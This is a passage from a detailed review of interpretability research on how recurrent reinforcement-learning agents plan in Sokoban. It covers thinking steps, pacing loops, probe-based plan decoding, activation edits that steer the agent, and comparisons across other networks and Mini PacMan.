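The paper's text gives the second length as 4 at one point, but it describes the levels as having corridors of 6 squares.

The agent needs one more thinking step for every four extra squares. If the plan advances along the corridor at a steady rate, these figures imply a rate of three to six squares per move, compared with the nine that the network's kernels allow.

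A simple rule such as "never push a box into the mouth of a corridor" should take equally long to apply whatever the corridor's length, so the results are evidence against such a rule. They don't by themselves show that the network is building a route, because in a convolutional network any information about the far end takes longer to reach the mouth of a longer corridor.

The decoded plans suggest that this information takes the form of a route. Bush and colleagues show the agent's planned path in five levels with corridors of 14 squares. After the third tick, the agent plans to step straight into the near box and push it onto the target. Over the next thinking steps, a line of arrows grows backward from the box at the far end towards the corridor's mouth. When the line reaches the target square there, the planned first push changes. In one level, the agent had planned to push the near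 box up onto the target, but now plans to push it right, out of the way. In another, the planned push changes from right to down.

The change makes sense because the arrows mark where the agent itself will walk. Once its path crosses the target square, that square has to stay free until the agent has passed through. The agent fails all five levels without thinking steps and solves all five with five thinking steps.

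In a related set of 200 levels, the corridors vary in length and the agent starts one square from the near box. The agent solves none of these levels by default but solves the vast majority when given thinking steps. Extra computation is unusually helpful in these levels because a single early push decides the outcome and the agent has almost no time to plan before it.

### The gain on ordinary levels

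The gain is smaller on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six thinking steps raised the success rate of FAR.AI's agent on medium validation levels by 4.7%. That takes it from 76.6% to about 80% if the increase is relative, or about 81% if it is in percentage points. In the path-channel paper, they report the same increase from showing the network the first picture ten times, so it is unclear exactly how many steps produced it.

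Thinking steps help more on harder levels, where the shortest solution is longer. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four moves too early. This fits the corridor result, where taking a quick reward ruins the rest of the level.

Thinking steps may do more than prevent rash pushes. Even without them, the agent takes more than six moves on average to place its first box across all levels, so it usually has some time to plan. The researchers think the extra steps also help the network find a more complete solution.

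More thinking steps don't always help. In one example, six thinking steps stop the agent from walking back and forth several times before its first push. In another, they lead to a longer solution, because the agent starts with a different box and has to walk back for the others. The success rate on medium levels also drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the agent solves one level from a public collection with up to 16 steps but fails it with 32 or more.

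One possible reason is that long runs of identical pictures are unusual input for this network. During training, the same picture appeared twice in a row only when the agent walked into something it could not move. The network's activations may drift when the picture stays the same for much longer. The levels that remain unsolved even with plenty of ticks also suggest that many failures have other causes.

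### Walking in circles to gain time

FAR.AI's agent can't choose to stand still, but it sometimes walks in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move, so training should discourage loops that serve no purpose. But a loop can raise the agent's total score if the network uses the time to improve its plan. A four-move loop loses 0.4 points, while a push that makes the level unsolvable forfeits the 10-point bonus for finishing.

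The researchers recorded 13,702 cycles on medium validation levels, counting overlapping cycles as one. Most began within the first five moves, when the plan is least complete and a bad push can do the most harm. On hard levels, they used the box probe to compare the plan at each move in a cycle with the plan at a move outside a cycle at the same point in another episode.

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
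|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Increase in F1 per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Increase in plan length per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Cycles therefore tend to start when the plan is poor, and the plan improves about 60% faster during them. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers matched the moves by time but not by starting F1 score, and a plan at 51% has more room to improve than one at 68%. The plan also loses a square whenever the agent pushes a box, which can happen only outside a cycle. This would make the plan appear to grow more slowly outside cycles even if the network extended it equally fast.

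Experiments that change the agent's situation avoid these problems. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also let the agent reach the point where it was about to begin a cycle, then replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path it had taken after walking the cycle, for at least 30 moves. In those levels, the cycle evidently did little except give the network more time.

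In a third experiment, the researchers trained new agents for 800 million moves and gave them the option to stand still. The penalty for moving was 0.1 points, as before, and the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was smaller. The total time they spent in cycles, including standing still, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so they were evidently standing still instead of moving in cycles. The agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

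Some cycles have other causes. An agent in an unsolvable position often circles until time runs out, so the researchers left out late cycles in the retraining experiment. In a simple level with two equally good paths, the agent takes three steps right, comes back and goes left. This cycle looks more like switching between routes than waiting for a plan to form.

Taufeeque and colleagues call most cycles deliberate. The evidence supports this in the sense that training favoured cycles because they gave the network useful time. It doesn't show that the network represents that it is pacing, and their probe for that property performed poorly.

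### Planning while the agent walks

In ordinary play, the network can also improve its plan while the agent makes useful moves. Anokhin and colleagues studied how much computation their single-pass Sokoban agents can postpone to later moves. They trained one version that carries its state from move to move and another that starts afresh on each move, with roughly equal computation per move.

The table shows the share of 1,000 unfiltered test levels that the agents solved after 50 million training moves, averaged over three training runs. It covers the largest of three computation budgets. For each number of layers, the researchers chose the design with the highest training reward.

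| Layers | State carried over | State reset at every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A single-layer agent does very poorly if it starts afresh at every move, but it solves 96% of the levels if it carries its state from one move to the next. The whole board is always visible, so the state helps mainly by preserving unfinished computation. Agents without it need many layers to do the same work within one move. The advantage of carrying state disappears at 16 layers, possibly because deep recurrent networks are harder to train.

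To see whether the computation that carries over is planning, Anokhin and colleagues probed four networks that carry their state, with one, two, four and eight layers. As described earlier, the two-layer agent's plan caught up with the four-layer agent's within a few moves. (The two-layer agent had the design behind the 98.5% in the table, but the 98.7% comes from a four-layer design with wider layers than the one they probed.) The one-layer agent's plan narrowed the gap with the eight-layer agent's but never closed it, although the two agents solved similar numbers of levels.

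The researchers interpret this as the shallower agent continuing to plan during later moves, early enough to avoid mistakes. But their probe comparison uses only the 906 test levels that all four agents solved, so it excludes the levels where slow planning would matter most, those where an incomplete early plan might have led an agent to fail.

### When planning appears during training

Training also improves the plan, and parts of the mechanism appear very early. In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of FAR.AI's network from different stages of training to find out when the winner-takes-all weights developed. They averaged the weights with which each short-term box direction acts on itself, $w_{\text{self}}$, and on the other directions, $w_{\text{cross}}$, and combined the two averages into one measure:

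$$D = \frac{w_{\text{self}} - w_{\text{cross}}}{|w_{\text{self}}| + |w_{\text{cross}}|}.$$

If directions strengthen themselves and inhibit one another, $w_{\text{self}}$ is positive, $w_{\text{cross}}$ is negative and $D$ is exactly 1. For the first 10 million training moves, both averages were close to zero and $D$ was about −1, the reverse of the final pattern. $D$ then rose quickly and reached 1 at about 19 million moves, less than 1% of the 2 billion in the full training run.

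$D$ equals 1 once the two averages have the right signs, however small they are, so the inhibition may still have been weak at 19 million moves. The weights kept growing for the rest of training, until the average self-connection was about 0.5 and the average inhibition about 0.2.

The benefit of thinking steps took somewhat longer to develop. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compared, throughout training, the solve rates of FAR.AI's agent with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the difference had appeared by 70 million moves, and it grew slightly until 200 million. After that, it stayed stable on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network got better at deciding for itself when to take extra time, so forced thinking steps would add less.

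The agent kept improving long after this point.

| Training moves | Unfiltered test levels solved | Medium validation levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

After 100 million moves of training, the network already had winner-takes-all weights with the right signs and got most of the benefit from thinking steps, yet it solved fewer than half of the medium levels. The later gains must come from something else, perhaps stronger kernels that extend routes further or better rules for avoiding traps, but nobody has traced the cause.

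Bush and colleagues looked for a direct link between their own network's plan and its benefit from thinking steps. They saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves, and trained new 1x1 probes for each copy because the labels depend on how that copy plays. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when they held it still for five moves at the start of each level.

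Probe scores correlated strongly with how much the copies gained from the extra time. The gain became reliable only once the probes could decode the labels well. This was true of all three layers. The probe scores rose mostly at the beginning of training, although after 50 million moves they were still somewhat below those of the finished network. The ability to improve a plan during thinking steps also appeared early, at about the same stage as the gain in solved levels.

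This correlation is limited evidence because almost everything about an agent improves during training. A probe for some other useful property, such as whether a box is stuck in a corner, might correlate just as closely with the benefit of thinking steps. The 50 copies also come from a single training run, and each differs only slightly from the one before, so they provide much less evidence than 50 separately trained agents would. The rise in probe scores might also have an unrelated cause, since an untrained agent wanders and its future route is hard to predict from any activations.

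Intervening on the plan's activations removes these confounds. The network's weights and the level stay the same, so general improvement during training cannot explain a change in behaviour.

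## How the plan sets the next move, and what happens when it is edited

An edit to the plan is easier to interpret if we know how the plan normally becomes a move. A box's route shows where the box will go, but not how the agent will get into position to push it. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how FAR.AI's network turns the box routes into a route for the agent and then selects the next move.

### From box routes to the next move

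The network copies each push from a box channel to an agent channel and shifts it by one square. For example, L1H17 marks squares from which a box will move down, and L1H18 marks squares from which the agent will move down. The kernels that connect them shift the activation up one square, to where the agent will stand for the push.

These kernels also reverse the sign of the activation, because L1H17 marks routes with negative values and L1H18 with positive ones. The kernels for gates $i$ and $o$ have positive weights, so a negative input makes both gates negative. The kernel for $j$ has negative weights, so the same input opens that gate. If $i$ and $o$ are both −0.8 and $j$ is 0.9, then, leaving out the old cell state,

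$$h = o \tanh(i\,j) = -0.8 \times \tanh(-0.72) \approx 0.49 .$$

The two negative gates cancel each other out. This depends on FAR.AI's version of the output gate, which can take negative values.

The copied moves cover only the pushes. The agent channels' own extension kernels then add the walk to the box, so together these channels hold the agent's whole route.

To act, the network needs only the first step of that route. Four channels in the top layer, one for each direction, isolate this step at the agent's square. Their gates copy the agent channels, and some also subtract the box channels. A simplified column of five squares shows the effect of the subtraction. The agent is at the top, with a box below it and the target at the bottom.

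| Square, from the top | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent will move down from here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box will move down from here | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting the box route from the agent route leaves a positive value only on the agent's square, because the two routes overlap except at their ends. When the agent walks without a box, there is no box route to subtract and the whole walk would remain, so the network also uses the agent's position. At the first tick of each move, L2H27 marks the agent's square, which raises the forget gate of all four next-action channels there. The agent channels for each direction then suppress the next-action channels for the other three directions. By the second tick, the next-action channel for the coming move is strongly active on the agent's square.

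This is the only place where the researchers found the forget gate to be important. They had measured only a small loss when they replaced this gate with its average, which may be because they did so just at the first tick, and the next-action channels become active at the second.

By the third tick, the network has copied the maximum of each next-action channel to every square of a matching pooled channel. The output network has separate weights for every square, so without this step it would have to detect the move at each position where the agent might stand. L2H27, one of the pooled channels, marks the agent's position at the first tick and signals a move to the left at the third. The pooled values come from the previous tick, so a change to the route at the third tick probably comes too late to affect the current move.

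This mechanism can extract the next step, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't yet explain how or when the network makes these switches.

### Removing a finished move and bringing in the next

After each move, the stored route contains one step too many, which the new picture of the board corrects. At the first tick, the encoder detects the agent and boxes in their new positions. Many of the merged kernels that feed the path channels respond to these objects with the opposite sign to the one that marks a route, so they cancel the route at those positions.

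When the agent pushes a box right from square 2 to square 3, the agent ends up on square 2. In L1H13, a channel for pushes to the right, the encoder makes a negative contribution on the agent's square. This removes the finished push and stops the backward extension kernel from restoring it. The signals that normally stop a route at its starting point move with the agent and boxes, so the network doesn't need a separate mechanism to track which moves it has made.

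Taufeeque and colleagues base this explanation on the shape of the kernels and on the contributions they measured in an example level. It would be stronger if they had removed the negative contributions and found that finished moves stayed in the plan.

Removing a move also lets the network transfer a later move on the same square from its long-term channel to a short-term one. To see how, the researchers measured what each channel contributed to the gates of L1H17, the short-term channel for down, averaging over squares where a box moved right at time 0 and another push went down later.

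The long-term channel L0H14 contributes to the output gate of L1H17 both before and after the push to the right. But until that push happens, L0H9, a short-term channel for right, makes a large negative contribution to gate $j$. The gate stays nearly closed, so "down" can't become active in L1H17. Suppose that the other inputs to $j$ add up to 2 and L0H9 contributes −6. The gate's value before and after the push would be

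$$\sigma(2-6) \approx 0.02, \qquad \sigma(2) \approx 0.88 .$$

Once the agent has pushed the box right, L0H9 is no longer active on that square, so the gate opens. "Down" then enters the short-term channel from L0H14 and from L0H2, another short-term channel for down. Because the end of the first move triggers this transfer, the network doesn't have to store when the second move is due.

### Editing whole routes with probe vectors

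If the plan controls the agent's moves, changing it should change the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues tested this on their network with the weights of their 1x1 probes. To make the network represent a square as class $k$, such as LEFT or NEVER, they added the probe's vector for that class to the 32 cell-state activations at that square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k .$$

The probe's score for that class then becomes

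$$w_k^{\top}(g_{x,y} + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2 ,$$

so it always rises by the same amount, whatever the square's activations were. The scores for the other classes may also change, depending on how similar their vectors are to $w_k$.

The researchers made two sets of levels in which the agent could choose between a short route and a longer one. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. They tried to make it take the longer one by editing its plan.

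| | Agent-Shortcut levels | Box-Shortcut levels |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | two paths to the part of the board with all the boxes and targets | two routes for one box, while the other three boxes start next to targets |
| Where they added NEVER | squares on the agent's short path | squares on the box's short route |
| Where they added a direction | the first square of the long path | the box's starting square |
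| When they stopped adding the direction | when the agent stepped onto that square | when the agent pushed the box off that square |

They repeated the NEVER edit at every move of the episode. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so making it take a wrong turn or get stuck wasn't enough. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The copies are useful because the network's kernels don't process all directions alike, but they are less informative than 200 independent designs would be.

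As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with vectors taken from untrained, randomly initialised probes and scaled to a similar length. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the success rates over five sets of vectors.

| Levels | Layer edited | Trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent-Shortcut | 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
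| Agent-Shortcut | 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | 1 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | 2 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box-Shortcut | 3 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

Trained vectors worked better than random ones in every layer and gave nearly the same result each time. Results from the random vectors varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, they succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels.

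This probably happens because the levels offer only two routes. The edit adds the same vector to the squares of the short route at every move, and some random vectors may disturb those squares enough to make the agent avoid them, which leaves only the long route. Disturbance may also account for some of the success with trained vectors, although it doesn't easily explain why they worked so consistently. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. In layer 1, trained vectors beat random ones by only 25 points, less than twice the standard deviation of the random vectors' results.

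The decoded plans are further evidence. Bush and colleagues show these plans for several levels after four moves, with and without an edit to the last layer. With the edit, the decoded plan follows the long route. Adding a probe's vector to a square automatically raises that probe's score there, so the edited squares are not informative by themselves. But the researchers added a vector to only one square of the long route, so the network must have produced the remaining arrows.

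### Stronger edits and edits to more squares

Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits by multiplying each vector by a factor $\alpha$, so that

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + \alpha w_k ,$$

and added directions to between zero and three squares at the start of the long route. The edits worked best at intermediate strengths. A weak edit barely changed the plan, while a very strong one probably produced activations unlike any the network had encountered in training. Editing more squares helped when $\alpha$ was low but reduced the success rate when it was high. This fits the same explanation, since several strong edits would disturb the network more than one.

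They then left out the NEVER edits and tried to attract the agent to the long route with directions alone. Success rates fell in both sets of levels, but much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The researchers suggest that the network plans the two kinds of route differently, and that it relies more on avoiding squares marked NEVER when it plans agent paths.

The positions of the edits could also explain the difference. In a Box-Shortcut level, the edit adds a direction on the box's own square, where the long and short routes need different directions. If this network has the same winner-takes-all competition as FAR.AI's, strengthening one direction there would directly suppress the other. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the edit adds a direction on the first square of the long path, which isn't part of the short path, so the short path keeps all its activation unless the NEVER edit removes it.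 Separating these explanations would require editing a square that both agent paths share but leave in different directions.

### Steering the agent towards solutions it misses

The edits described so far made the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play in the 200 corridor levels that it fails without thinking steps. It fails them because it pushes the nearby box onto the target at the corridor's mouth.

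One edit marked the target at the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would later cross on its way in. The other specified which way to push the nearby box to get it out of the way. The researchers tried each edit alone and then both together. They repeated the edits at every tick until the agent moved the nearby box, then let it play the rest of the level without further edits. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent solved the level.

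With suitable strengths and layers, the edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, much as extra thinking steps did. The edit to the agent's path is especially informative because it adds only a later step, onto the target square, and doesn't specify what should happen to the nearby box. For the agent to solve the level, the network has to change the push so that the square stays free, which is also how the plan changed during thinking steps.

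In layer 2, the edit to the agent's path worked very well, but the edit to the box's push did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between the agent's path and the box's push in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. By layer 3, a change to the agent's path would come too late to trigger that check, but the network could still change the push itself.

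That would explain the pattern, although the third layer's output returns to the first layer at the next tick, so information about a conflict can affect the push at more than one point. The probe vectors might also match the activations that the network uses better in some layers than in others. A more direct test would be to look for the connections that carry information about a conflict from the agent's path to the box's route.

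### Changing one move at a time in FAR.AI's network

The handmade levels give the agent an obvious alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, set themselves a harder task by trying to change individual moves in the hard Boxoban levels. They also used a more precise edit. If $p$ is the probe's vector for a class and $h$ contains the activations that the probe reads, the edited activations are

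$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p^{\top}h).$$

This is the smallest change that raises the class's score to $\alpha$, and it leaves the activations unchanged if the score is already that high. $\alpha$ is a target score here, whereas Bush and colleagues used it as a multiplier. For the direction probes, the FAR.AI group also set the scores of the other four classes to zero. They searched for the most effective $\alpha$ and found it was 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions.

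The box edits often failed when the new direction would have led to a simple deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall. The researchers therefore reported two scores. The average score counts each of the three alternatives to the original direction separately. The best-case score counts the position as a success if at least one of them works.

In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues used the same approach to edit channels instead of probe directions. For 10,000 moves from Boxoban levels, they changed the channels' activations to make the agent choose a different move. The table combines both papers' results. The channel scores appear to use the best-case count, because the paper compares them with the probes' best-case scores.

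| What the researchers edited | Best-case success | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 | – |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% ± 0.4 | – |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 | – |
| Box channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 | – |
| Agent channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 | – |
| Box directions, through a probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 49.3% ± 2.0 |
| Agent directions, through a probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 | 7.1% ± 0.3 |
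| Next box to push, through a probe | 15.1% ± 2.5 | 5.5% ± 1.0 |
| Next target to fill, through a probe | 13.2% ± 2.0 | 4.6% ± 0.8 |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels confirm that the output network uses them, but are weak evidence about planning, because these channels come at the end of the process and contain only the next move. The box channels are further from the output and hold whole routes, so their score of 86.3% is better evidence that the plan controls the agent.

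Best-case scores are much higher partly because they count a success if any of three attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% therefore doesn't show that deadlocks caused most of the failures. For agent directions, the average of 7.1% is almost exactly a third of the best-case score, so when an edit to the agent's direction worked at all, it nearly always worked for only one of the three alternatives.

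Edits to the next box and next target scored low. Probes could predict the next box fairly well, but editing through the same probe changed the outcome in only 5.5% of attempts. The network may represent the order of the boxes elsewhere, or the order may follow from the routes without a separate decision. Either would allow a probe to predict the next box without giving the researchers a way to change it.

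### Why edits to the agent's route give such different results

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in up to 98.8% of their levels, while the scores for agent edits in FAR.AI's network range from 7.1% to 53.2%. The experiments measured different things, so the lower scores don't mean that agent routes matter less in FAR.AI's network.

Bush and colleagues counted whole levels that the agent solved by a chosen route. That is a demanding outcome, but the setup made it easier to achieve because each level had two viable routes and the researchers suppressed the short one throughout the episode. Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves on ordinary levels, where the alternatives might be pointless or harmful. They edited only one square, so the activations on the surrounding squares still supported the original plan.

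In many of the test moves, the agent also pushed a box. The box channels largely determine such moves, so changing only the agent channels may have no effect. The researchers attribute the 53.2% score to this and say they didn't filter out pushes. A score for walking moves alone would be a fairer measure of the agent channels.

The effect of editing the plan depends on the level, as two toy levels in the 2024 paper show. In one, the agent can reach the only box by either of two equally good paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues used the agent probe to add arrows along one path at the first move, the agent followed whichever path they chose. In the other level, which is nearly empty, they used the box probe to set the first four moves of a detour. The agent made those moves, but as soon as the edits stopped, it formed a shorter route and took that.

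A single edit can thus settle a choice between equal routes, but the network may soon replace a bad route. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret, because the edited activation might have no effect on behaviour, or the edit might work briefly before the network corrects it. The researchers also found that agent edits became less effective as the number of possible paths grew, while box edits continued to guide the agent. They take this as a sign that the network prioritises box routes, which is consistent with how it copies pushes from box channels to agent channels.

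### Do the probes find what controls the agent?

In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation" of the plan, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely vary with the route.

The agent results support this. Editing the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The low scores for the next-box and next-target probes are an even clearer case of prediction without control. For box routes, the difference is only 3.8 points, and the margins of error overlap. The two papers may also have used levels of different difficulty, since the 2024 edits used the hard set and the later paper uses medium levels unless it states otherwise. The box-route comparison is too weak to show that the box probe found something that doesn't affect behaviour.

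Edits made through the probe changed the agent's moves, so the probe had detected something that affects behaviour. In 2024, the same group used these results to argue that the network's plan was causal. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in their own network, where edits with probe vectors changed the agent's route over whole episodes.

The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if we split a probe's vector into two parts,

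$$w = w_{\text{path}} + w_{\text{other}} ,$$

where $w_{\text{path}}$ contains the weights on path channels and $w_{\text{other}}$ contains the rest. Adding $w$ changes the route through the first part, while the second part changes activations that may have no effect or may interfere with the edit. A probe can therefore be a usable but imprecise tool for changing the plan. The overall success of an edit doesn't show which of its weights were responsible.

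The researchers could test this in FAR.AI's network by editing with each part separately, at the same strength and on the same levels. If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, $w_{\text{path}}$ should work at least as well as the full vector, and $w_{\text{other}}$ should have little effect. The same test isn't yet possible in Bush and colleagues' network, because nobody has identified its path channels.

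## Results on other networks, boards and games

Most of the evidence so far comes from two trained networks. Training starts from random weights, so another run could produce a network that plays the same game differently. To see how far the findings extend, researchers have studied more networks of the same design, other designs and another game. They have also tested the two original networks on boards unlike any in their training.

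### Four more training runs

In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained separately. They used an automatic method instead of labelling another 384 channels by hand. For each channel, the method computes how well the activations predict future box or agent moves in each direction, trying different shifts and both signs. A channel gets a label if its AUC is above 95%. It counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and as short-term if the reverse is true.

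The table shows what the method found in the original network and the four new ones. The box and agent totals include the long-term channels.

| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Long-term channels | Next action, local | Next action, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| New 1 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| New 2 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New 3 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
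| New 4 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of all five | 26.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The counts are rough. In the original network, the researchers had found 20 box channels and 10 agent channels by hand, and the automatic labels match theirs with an F1 of 73.7%. Some of the extra box channels probably mix two directions, since such a channel can still predict one of them well. The method is more reliable for showing that path channels exist than for counting them. A network that stored its routes in another form would have few channels above 95%, but all five networks have at least 28.

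The split between long-term and short-term channels is less certain. By the automatic count, the first new network has only two long-term channels, while the original network has one for each of the four box directions. The new network may store some later pushes in channels that the method missed, or it may not store them separately.

In every network, the averaged kernels between box channels show the forward and backward extension patterns. Taufeeque and colleagues say in one place that most of the networks have the winner-takes-all pattern, and in another that all of them do.

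This is good evidence that the design and training method regularly lead to path channels and extension kernels. But the comparison covers only the networks' structure. The experiments that erased stored routes, reversed negative values at walls or steered the agent all used the original network.

### One layer with nine ticks, or nine layers with one

Bush and colleagues applied their whole procedure to two DRC agents shaped differently from the original and to a network without recurrence. They also did some initial probing in a second game.

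| Agent and game | Labels probed | Evidence of plans forming | Edits with probe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9), Sokoban | agent approach and box push direction | scores tick by tick, example levels | yes |
| DRC(9,1), Sokoban | agent approach and box push direction | scores move by move, example levels | yes |
| Residual network, Sokoban | agent approach and box push direction | four example levels | yes |
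| DRC(3,3), Mini PacMan | the agent's path over the next 16 moves | four example episodes | no |

They published the probe scores and editing success rates for these agents only as charts, without the numbers. They describe all of this work as preliminary, but they ran the same three kinds of test on the first three agents as on the main network.

DRC(1,9) has one layer that runs nine times per move, and DRC(9,1) has nine layers that each run once. Both make nine layer updates per move, as DRC(3,3) does. The researchers trained these two networks for 100 million moves instead of 250 million and used fewer episodes for the probes, 500 for training and 250 for testing.

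After this training, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels. The 1x1 probes clearly beat the baseline for both labels, and 3x3 probes added little, so this network also stores the facts about a square at that square's position. Over five thinking steps, or 45 ticks, the decoded plan became a better predictor of the agent's later moves. Edits to the agent's path worked very well in the levels that had both a short and a long route. Edits to box routes worked less well, but still much better than random vectors.

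However, thinking steps barely helped this agent solve levels. With five steps, it solved only 0.8% more of the medium levels, which could be due to chance. Apparently, a plan can become a better predictor of what the agent will do without making the agent much more successful.

DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% on medium levels from five thinking steps. Probes read box pushes reliably only in its upper layers (6, 7 and 8), and the agent's moves only in layers 8 and 9. The decoded plans took more moves to form than those of DRC(1,9) and DRC(3,3). This is what one would expect if DRC(9,1) extends routes in the same way as FAR.AI's network. With box routes in three layers, each running once per move, a route could grow by only about three squares per move from each end.

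The researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by 4 for edits to DRC(9,1) to work. Edits generally succeeded most in the layers where probes were most accurate. The one clear exception was that changing a box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though probes decoded box pushes somewhat more accurately in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network finalizes its box routes in layer 6 and that later layers only pass them on. Edits to the agent's path worked better in later layers, which is consistent with the network planning the box routes before the agent's own moves.

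FAR.AI tested an even smaller agent, DRC(1,1), which makes a single layer update per move. According to the path-channel paper, six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels from 28.1% to 33.9%. The full DRC(3,3) agent went from 76.6% to 81.3%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Extra time therefore helped the smallest agent at least as much in absolute terms, but it still solved far fewer levels.

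### A network without recurrence

Bush and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet), a stack of blocks that each add their output to their input. It has 24 blocks with two convolutions each. It has no memory between moves, so any planning it does must start afresh at each move.

The 1x1 probes predicted box pushes increasingly well up to about the tenth block, and the agent's moves up to about the sixteenth. The scores fell after those points. Bush and colleagues infer that the network first determines how to move the boxes and then how the agent should walk. The scores could fall because the final blocks keep only the next move and drop the rest of the route, which the network won't use again.

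In the four published examples, the box routes change from block to block much as the DRC agent's routes change from tick to tick. In one level, two boxes on the left first have routes to the same target. One of them can't reach any other target, and by the tenth block the other box has a route to a target further away. By the tenth block, the plan is a complete solution in two of the four levels. The sample is small, and all four examples show the first move of an episode.

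Bush and colleagues again multiplied the probe vectors by 4 to edit the plan. The edits worked very well in the first block for both kinds of level, although probes are less accurate there than in later blocks. They suggest that the network forms an initial plan in this block, where it is easiest to change.

Edits to the first block may change the agent's route without changing a plan. Wall squares always have the label NEVER, so a probe on the first block probably relies heavily on activations that mark walls. Adding its NEVER vector to the short route may then have much the same effect as drawing a wall across it, and any competent player would take the long way round a wall, whether or not the first block contained a plan. This objection applies less to edits in later blocks, where edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to box routes, consistent with the order in which the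 probes improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which solved 59.4% of medium levels. They reported in 2024 that the ResNet causally represents its plan, but the summary of their findings is inconsistent about which other results also held for this network.

### Mini PacMan

All these agents play Sokoban, where boxes move only when the agent pushes them. In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food from every open square of a maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a special pill lets it eat the ghosts for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on random 13x13 mazes for 250 million moves.

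The first probes targeted agent approach direction, as in Sokoban, and showed little sign of it. This label fits the game poorly because the agent has to visit every square to finish a level. Nearly every square therefore has a next visit, which is often far in the future and depends on where the ghosts go.

After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict the agent's path if they counted only its next 16 moves. They tried one label that includes the direction of each move and another that only says whether the agent will cross the square. (They describe the labels as marking squares the agent steps off in one place and squares it steps onto in another.)

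The 3x3 probes did much better than the 1x1 probes on the label with directions, but only slightly better on the label without them. The network might store directions across several neighbouring positions, or it might store only which squares the agent will cross. In the second case, a 3x3 probe could often still decode the direction, because its input would show which neighbouring squares are also on the path. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

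The scores were relatively low. In the example episodes, the decoded squares usually form connected paths that lengthen over time, as in Sokoban. But the paths often end at a pill or an edible ghost, however many moves away it is, and large parts of them change from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues conclude that their 16-move labels only correlate with whatever the agent uses. They chose these labels after others had failed and did not edit the plan, so the results justify studying this agent further but are not yet evidence that it plans as the Sokoban agents do.

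### Boards with no agent or with extra boxes

Bush and colleagues also gave their main Sokoban agent unfamiliar boards. In one set of levels, they removed the agent from the board. No training level looked like this, and no move could have had any effect. Routes from boxes to targets still formed in all five published examples.

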